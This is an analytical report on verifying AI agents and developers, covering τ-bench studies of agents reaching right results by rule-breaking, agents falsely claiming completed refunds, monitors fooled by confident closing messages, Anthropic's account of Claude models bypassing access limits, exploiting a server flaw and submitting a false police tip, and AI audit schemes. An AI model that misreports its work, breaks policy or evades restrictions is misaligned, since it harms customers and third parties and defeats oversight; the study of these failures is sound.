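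Judges' written reasons can mislead in the same way. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges up to an hour to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

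The experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) also found no clear effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries. Training or experience may matter, since a similar experiment, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), found that the law swayed 91 American law students but sympathy did not, while 31 federal judges showed the opposite pattern.

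These findings are a problem for courts that review decisions by reading the stated reasons for them. When a court sends a veteran's case back for a better explanation, the Board may be able to write one without changing whatever led to the original decision.

Some psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had overstated their case. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes their dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised debate over introspection. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they solve a problem, even if their later explanations are unreliable. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can resemble thinking aloud. But the probe experiments suggest that the answer may be largely determined before the model starts to write, so the chain of thought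 can also resemble a later explanation.

Researchers can give a model the same case 30 times and change one fact about the defendant each time, which a court cannot do. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one odd behaviour at one or two dollars. These experiments can reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out, but only if the investigator thinks to vary it.

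## How often do AI agents get the right result by the wrong procedure?

An agent leaves a record of what it did as well as what it wrote, including every search, database change and message to a customer. Anyone with that record can compare the agent's steps with the rules without knowing why it took them, so conformity is easier to check than faithfulness.

Suppose an airline gives refunds to insured passengers who are too ill to fly. Before refunding a $200 ticket, the agent must confirm the insurance, receive a doctor's note sent before departure, tell the passenger the amount and wait for a yes. A request can then end in four ways:

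| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the procedure | It completes every step and refunds $200 to an insured passenger who is ill | An insured passenger is unconscious in hospital when the flight leaves and cannot send a note, so the agent refuses the refund |
| Agent breaks the procedure | It pays without checking anything, and the passenger happens to be insured and ill | It pays without checking, and the passenger is neither; or it tells an entitled passenger that it has paid when it hasn't |

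A *corrupt success* is a right result reached by a wrong procedure, as when an agent pays a refund without checking whether it is due, and it happens to be due. A *false success* is a failure that the agent reports as a success, as when it claims to have paid a refund that it didn't. Most tests of agents score only the end state, so a corrupt success gets the same score as a refund paid after every check.

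### Right database, broken rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common corrupt successes are on τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every airline and retail task four times, with another model playing the customer. τ-bench mainly checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. Cao and colleagues then had GPT-5 read the transcripts and apply four integrity checks:

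| Check | What it requires | A recorded success that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions obey the company's rules | Mistral changed a flight's destination, which the airline forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent tells the customer about the rules is true | Kimi invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims match its actions | A customer agreed to a transfer to a human colleague, and Mistral never made it |
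| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent gives match the data it retrieved | Kimi told a passenger that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm |

Two further checks covered whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every question. A success counted as clean only if it passed all six checks.

| Model and task | Successes | Clean successes | Share of successes that were corrupt | Success in all four trials | Clean success in all four trials |
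|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Mistral outscored Kimi on retail tasks but fell behind once violations were counted. The last column matters most to a company that wants every customer treated properly. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks cleanly in at least one of four attempts, but only 24% in all four, so it could usually follow the rules but did not do so reliably.

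In one of the worst cases, a passenger asked Mistral for an upgrade to a better cabin. Mistral understated the original fare, guessed the new one instead of looking it up, and quoted a difference of $69. The passenger agreed, but Mistral charged $209 to the passenger's gift card. The final booking exactly matched τ-bench's expected result, so the attempt earned full marks.

These results don't show whether following the rules made success more likely, because Cao and colleagues combined the six checks only for successful attempts. Their scores for each check over all attempts allow a rough estimate. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's lowest score was 84%, for policy compliance, so at most 84% of its attempts passed all six checks. At least 57% did, which would be the share if no attempt failed more than one check. Since 44% of attempts both succeeded and passed every check, attempts that passed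 every check succeeded between 52% (0.44 / 0.84) and 77% (0.44 / 0.57) of the time. GPT-5's overall success rate was 60%, so passing every check could have been good evidence of the right result or slight evidence against it.

### Does every violation matter?

The scoring is all-or-nothing, like that of the sepsis bundle, so failing one check is enough to count a success as corrupt. An agent that passed each of six checks 95% of the time would fail at least one in 26% of its successes if its lapses were independent (1 − 0.95⁶). GPT-5's corruption rate of 27% is therefore compatible with quite good performance on each check.

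The violations also vary in seriousness. Kimi failed a check because it told a customer that the cheapest tickets cannot be changed but didn't mention that passengers may pay for a better cabin. This omission counts as much as charging $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by risk.

Some corrupt successes are also bad results that τ-bench does not detect. A passenger who is told the wrong departure time and waits at the airport from 5 pm until 11 pm has had a bad result, even though the booking is correct. False statements about policies or data made up 55% of the violations in Mistral's airline successes and 65% in Kimi's. If the test checked whether the customer ended up with accurate information, many of these successes would count as failures, and the share of right results reached by a wrong procedure would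 fall.

GPT-5, which judged the transcripts, was also one of the three models being tested. Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline successes that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124. This shows that GPT-5 wrongly marked few successes as corrupt, but not how many violations it missed. If GPT-5 missed more violations in its own transcripts, it would look better relative to the other two models, and the check would not reveal this. The high rates for the other two models are more reliable, because counting any missed violations would only raise them.

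τ-bench has faults of its own. Mistral told one passenger that it could cancel a ticket that the rules did not allow it to cancel, and offered a $100 certificate that the rules did not allow either. The conversation ended before Mistral could do anything. The right answer was to leave the database alone, so the attempt counted as a success. With a real customer, who would have stayed for the refund, it would probably have been a plain failure. The simulated customer caused some of these accidents by ending the conversation in the same message that told the agent to go ahead.

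### When the agent wrongly reports success

False successes, in which an agent fails a task but claims to have completed it, are a separate group because τ-bench records them as failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 attempts by eight families of models at τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed success at the end, for example by saying that a refund had gone through. In another 44%, it admitted failure or handed the customer over, and the rest were unclear.

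False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the agent's work independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but telecom had only 15 false successes, and the tasks differed in other ways. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

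An agent's own report of success is therefore only moderate evidence. In the airline tasks, 1,404 of 1,797 attempts (78%) succeeded, and agents claimed success in 45% of the 393 failures. If they also claimed success in every successful attempt, a claim should raise a manager's confidence from 78% to about 89%.

Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" for 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a verdict. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the figure leaves out attempts that stopped without a verdict, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

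Companies often use a second language model to monitor an agent. Advani tested how well five models, with five different sets of instructions, could judge which successes were false and which were real. A judge's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 64%. It did no better, at 63%, when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

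The judges seem to have relied on the agent's confidence. They were consistently more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that failed but claimed success. Hiding the agent's closing message raised Sonnet's score from 58% to 64%, its best result. In AppWorld, where there was no closing message, the judges appeared to treat a long series of commands as a sign that the task was finished, and none scored above 54%.

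This is a reason to doubt that GPT-5 found all the violations in Cao and colleagues' transcripts. However, GPT-5 was looking for specific breaches and had to name the message where each occurred, whereas Advani's judges gave an overall verdict on whether the agent had finished.

A much simpler program did better. It learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs tend to appear in false successes, and scored 83% on tasks it had not seen. In AppWorld it used the sequence of commands instead and scored 95%, largely because agents that falsely claimed success had often read a lot of data and changed nothing. If staff had time to review a tenth of all τ²-bench attempts, the program would find 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. Half of the program's flags would be false alarms.

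That comparison is not exact, because the published rates imply that false successes made up nearly half of the judge's sample but about 7% of the program's. On the program's sample, the judge would still find about 13% of false successes and would flag roughly 8% of attempts. But only about 11% of its flags would be correct, compared with the 58% that Advani reports.

The program learns vocabulary, so its score fell to 67% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in 20% to 25% of cases. Training agents to avoid the program's flags would probably lead them to phrase false claims differently.

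For a refund, the company would do better to look for the payment in its own records. This would expose a refund that the agent never made, whatever the agent wrote, but not a refund to the wrong person, because the records would still contain that payment.

### Restrictions that protect other people

The record of a task usually covers only the person who set it, but many restrictions protect other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases where Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Some models got around a restriction to reach data that a site offered only with an access token or for a fee. Others used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on Claude's tool for fetching web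 pages.

An agent that takes paid data without paying may give its user a correct answer. The site's owner bears the cost, and checking the answer would not reveal this. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given.

The limits on the fetching tool are a different kind of restriction. A developer sets them because it cannot examine every address in advance. They give little protection if the agent decides when they apply, even though evading them once may hurt nobody.

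In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it in October.

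It is unclear whether Claude breached procedure. According to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but these "did not rule out form submissions". An auditor could reasonably argue either way about whether a false murder tip is destructive. If it isn't, Claude followed its written instructions and still did something indefensible. A better list of prohibitions would have included submitting any form to a real organisation.

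EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that 20 visa applications were also submitted on the US State Department's website before anyone noticed, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when they were discovered.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal. That is a judgement of the outcome, which depended partly on luck. If the tip had reached a detective, Claude's action could have wasted days of an investigation or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person. Anthropic does not seem to have been reassured by the mild outcome, since it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its report consists of examples, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude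 does these things.

### When following the rules blocks the right result

The passenger in hospital loses a refund because the agent follows the rule about the doctor's note in a case the rule shouldn't cover. τ-bench provides almost no evidence of how often this happens, because its expected results generally follow from the company's policy. An agent that correctly applies a bad policy therefore gets full marks.

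The nearest evidence concerns rigidity in a test rather than in an agent. In one task, a simulated passenger with a family emergency wanted to cancel a cheap, non-refundable ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change the date or add insurance after the purchase. It then found the passenger a new flight for $186, explained the cost and got a clear yes. The airline's policy allowed all of this. But the simulated passenger ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The attempt earned full marks because the database had not changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have scored zero, because the task's writers had not thought of that solution.

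Cao and colleagues describe a second case of the same kind, in which a widower confirmed a $771 booking that the agent never made. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that training an agent on such a test could teach it to stop after refusing. It would score higher by stopping than by looking for a permitted way to help.

Penalising violations without rewarding results would have a similar effect. An agent that refused every refund would never pay one against the rules, but it would fail every passenger entitled to one. Cao and colleagues avoid this by requiring the right end state as well as a clean procedure. Anthropic must strike the same balance when it modifies Claude's training to make such misbehaviour less likely, because an agent that stops at every obstacle will abandon some tasks it could have completed legitimately.

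The airline could instead let the agent pass hard cases to a person with the authority to make exceptions. That person could read the hospital's letter and waive the deadline for the doctor's note. Such transfers take staff time. τ-bench's rules allow them only for requests the agent cannot handle, so GPT-5 lost marks for unnecessary transfers.

It also works only if the agent passes on accurate information. In another τ-bench task, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded more compensation. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed the customer as a regular member, but then transferred the case to a human with a summary that began "Gold member". The benchmark counted this as a success too, because the database had not changed.

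## What does an audit of an AI developer's procedures establish?

Cao and colleagues read what the airline agents had done to find the rules they broke. Most official schemes for overseeing AI start instead with the company that built the model. An auditor can examine the company's management system, its evaluation of a particular model, or the model's behaviour, and a pass means something different in each case.

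| What the auditor examines | Typical evidence | What a pass asserts | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Policies, job descriptions, minutes, records of past reviews | The company has the required procedures and follows them | The procedures may be too weak to catch a dangerous model |
| Evaluation of a model | Test designs, raw results, the argument that links them to a conclusion | The company's conclusion about this model follows from its evidence | The tests may have missed something |
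| Model's behaviour | The auditor's own tests, or logs of real use | The model met a stated standard on these tasks | The model may behave differently on other tasks or after an update |

Suppose a company sells a program that shortlists job applicants, and its written procedure requires a monthly test for racial bias on 40 applicants from each of two groups. The program shortlists 50% of one group and 35% of the other. With samples of that size, a standard significance test would miss this difference more than 70% of the time. An auditor of the management system would find a signed test on file for every month and would pass the company. An auditor of the evaluation should notice that 40 applicants per group are too few. An auditor of the program's behaviour could run thousands of applications through it and measure the gap, but wouldn't learn whether the company would notice if the next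 version were worse. Only the management system covers products that the company has not built yet.

### What the present schemes require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) relies heavily on management systems. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding claims for public benefits. The provider of a system for one of these uses must have written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reporting, and must set out who is responsible for them. Before the provider sells the system, it must undergo a *conformity assessment*. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself by checking its quality management system and technical documents against the Act. For some biometric systems, an independent organisation, called a notified body, must do the assessment, and it can also ask for the training data and run further tests. The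 Act also sets requirements for the product itself, including "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it gives no figure.

Nobody knows yet whether compliant systems work better, because most of these duties are not in force. An amendment has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

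ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is open to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires an AI policy, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior managers. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation can leave out those it considers irrelevant if it explains why. An outside firm certifies an organisation by reading its documents and then checking that staff follow them. The firm returns every year, and the certificate lasts three years. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong or how dangerous its abilities may be, so two developers with very different models could both qualify.

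In the United States, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with the administration. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

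The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and those standards will be internal. The laxer a company's standards are, the more easily it can meet them. Companies can also revise their own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the weapons threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The change may be justified, but an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its policy does not need to ask why the policy changed.

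### Do certified companies perform better?

Researchers have compared certified and uncertified companies for two older management standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) found that companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to close than those that did not, and that the surviving adopters' sales, workforce and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

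These results are less favourable to the standard than they look. Managers who expect to expand have more reason to seek a certificate, and matching on past performance can't remove that difference. The certificate may also bring in customers without improving the product. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006) found that American factories grew faster after certification, and that changes in their operational performance did not explain the growth. The growth effect was larger in industries where buyers find it hard to judge suppliers.

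Pollution is a better test, because buyers' trust in a certificate does not change how much a facility pollutes. ISO 14001 requires a company to set environmental goals and manage its progress towards them, but sets no limits on emissions. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. This held after they allowed for each facility's past emissions, its record of obeying the law and its choice to seek certification. The emissions data came largely from the facilities' own reports, and such adjustments are never complete. The study is still evidence that a management standard can improve a result it doesn't specify.

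An average of this kind includes companies that got the certificate and changed very little. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that environmental performance improved less at ISO 14001 facilities that had implemented the standard poorly. Olivier Boiral (2012) compares certificates to university degrees, because some managers cram for the audit by updating the paperwork shortly before the auditor arrives. Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) found that certified suppliers in China complied more fully when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. The certificate was the same however fully a supplier complied, so a buyer who saw only the certificate could not tell the difference.

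The auditor's incentives matter too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the choice of auditor mattered on its own. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment.

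### Ritual or record

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing is a "ritual of verification", which reassures people more reliably than it informs them. In his account, auditors who cannot easily judge a hospital or university directly check its internal quality-control system instead. Organisations respond by building systems that auditors can examine, and staff come to spend their effort on making their work auditable. A clean report then reassures outsiders, who stop asking questions. After a scandal, people usually blame the particular audit and demand more auditing, rather than questioning auditing as a method.

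The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland, as its notified body, certified its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that EU law had not generally obliged a notified body to make surprise visits or test products, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. But a company that deceives its auditor can hide that evidence.

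PIP is one case of fraud, and Power's book is more an interpretation of British institutions than a measurement of what audits achieve. Potoski and Prakash found lower emissions at certified facilities, which suggests that certification is more than a ritual.

Defenders of audits usually argue that they create records and make particular people responsible, which can be useful even when an audit finds nothing. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2020) designed an internal audit for AI companies in which each stage produces documents, so that a later investigator can work out what the company knew and who approved the product. Someone who has to sign a claim that a model is safe also has more to lose if the claim is false. Regular reports make changes visible. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August report raised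 its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A procedure followed only for show would be unlikely to produce bad news about the company following it.

This defence assumes that someone competent and independent eventually reads the records. The lawyers who checked veterans' appeals were competent, but they worked for the organisation whose accuracy rate they were calculating.

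### Requiring a person to check the machine

The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An auditor can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained employee to use it, but will find it much harder to determine whether that employee catches the system's mistakes.

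In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and reviewed the evidence on whether people can provide it. He concluded that they mostly can't, because people often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and override it when it is right, and explanations of its output do not reliably help. He also argued that these policies do harm, because they make it acceptable to use a faulty algorithm and shift the blame for its errors onto an employee who could not have been expected to notice them.

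In a later experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. If a system classified 90% of scans correctly, the least experienced radiologists would classify about 74% correctly (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), so their oversight would make the results less accurate than the system's own.

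People sometimes do better. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores, probably because they could see information about the family that the scores didn't correctly reflect. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human oversight may therefore work worst where AI outperforms people, which is where an agency has the best case for using it.

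Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and to submit it to public review. An auditor could test oversight in use by slipping cases with known errors into an employee's work and counting how many the employee corrects. The auditor would also have to count the correct answers that the employee changes, because otherwise an employee who overrode every answer would get a perfect score.

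### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. The August 2026 report is long and detailed, and breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. An inspector checking it against a list of required sections would probably have passed it. But Anthropic would have published a report whether its models were safe or not, so publication alone is almost no evidence that they are safe (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

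One section concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could let the company's models improve faster than anyone can check them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy's threshold for this speedup. It is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the work.

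Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

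An estimate this close to a threshold can't show which side the true value is on. If the error in a figure of 1.97 were symmetrical with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough to justify leaving the doubt out of the public report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

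METR had found a different kind of fault in the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report had not established it. Much of the case rested on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, and the report had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered "no" and were a random sample of the staff, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Like a corrupt success, the report reached the right result through a faulty argument, and the fault could be found only by examining that argument.

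An outside reader's findings depend on what the company shows them and lets them publish. METR examined Anthropic's models or reports three times in the autumn of 2026. In September, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report. The November review came with a longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

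| METR's work | What it could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and the model itself for ten working days | Could review and edit it |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| November, research speed | The private report, extensive internal data, and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

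In November METR audited Anthropic's evaluation rather than the models' behaviour because, according to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's conclusions are also uncertain. Most of the team thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Estimates from the benchmark data alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed.

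Readers can't check the rest of the reasoning, because Anthropic withheld the evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Unlike a machine-checked proof, the review therefore has value only to the extent that readers trust METR. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

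Reviews like this are possible at more than one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering AI agents used inside the companies. But outsiders have mostly needed the developer's agreement to get this kind of access. The Next Web reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had gained the power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not used it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence that METR had to leave out.
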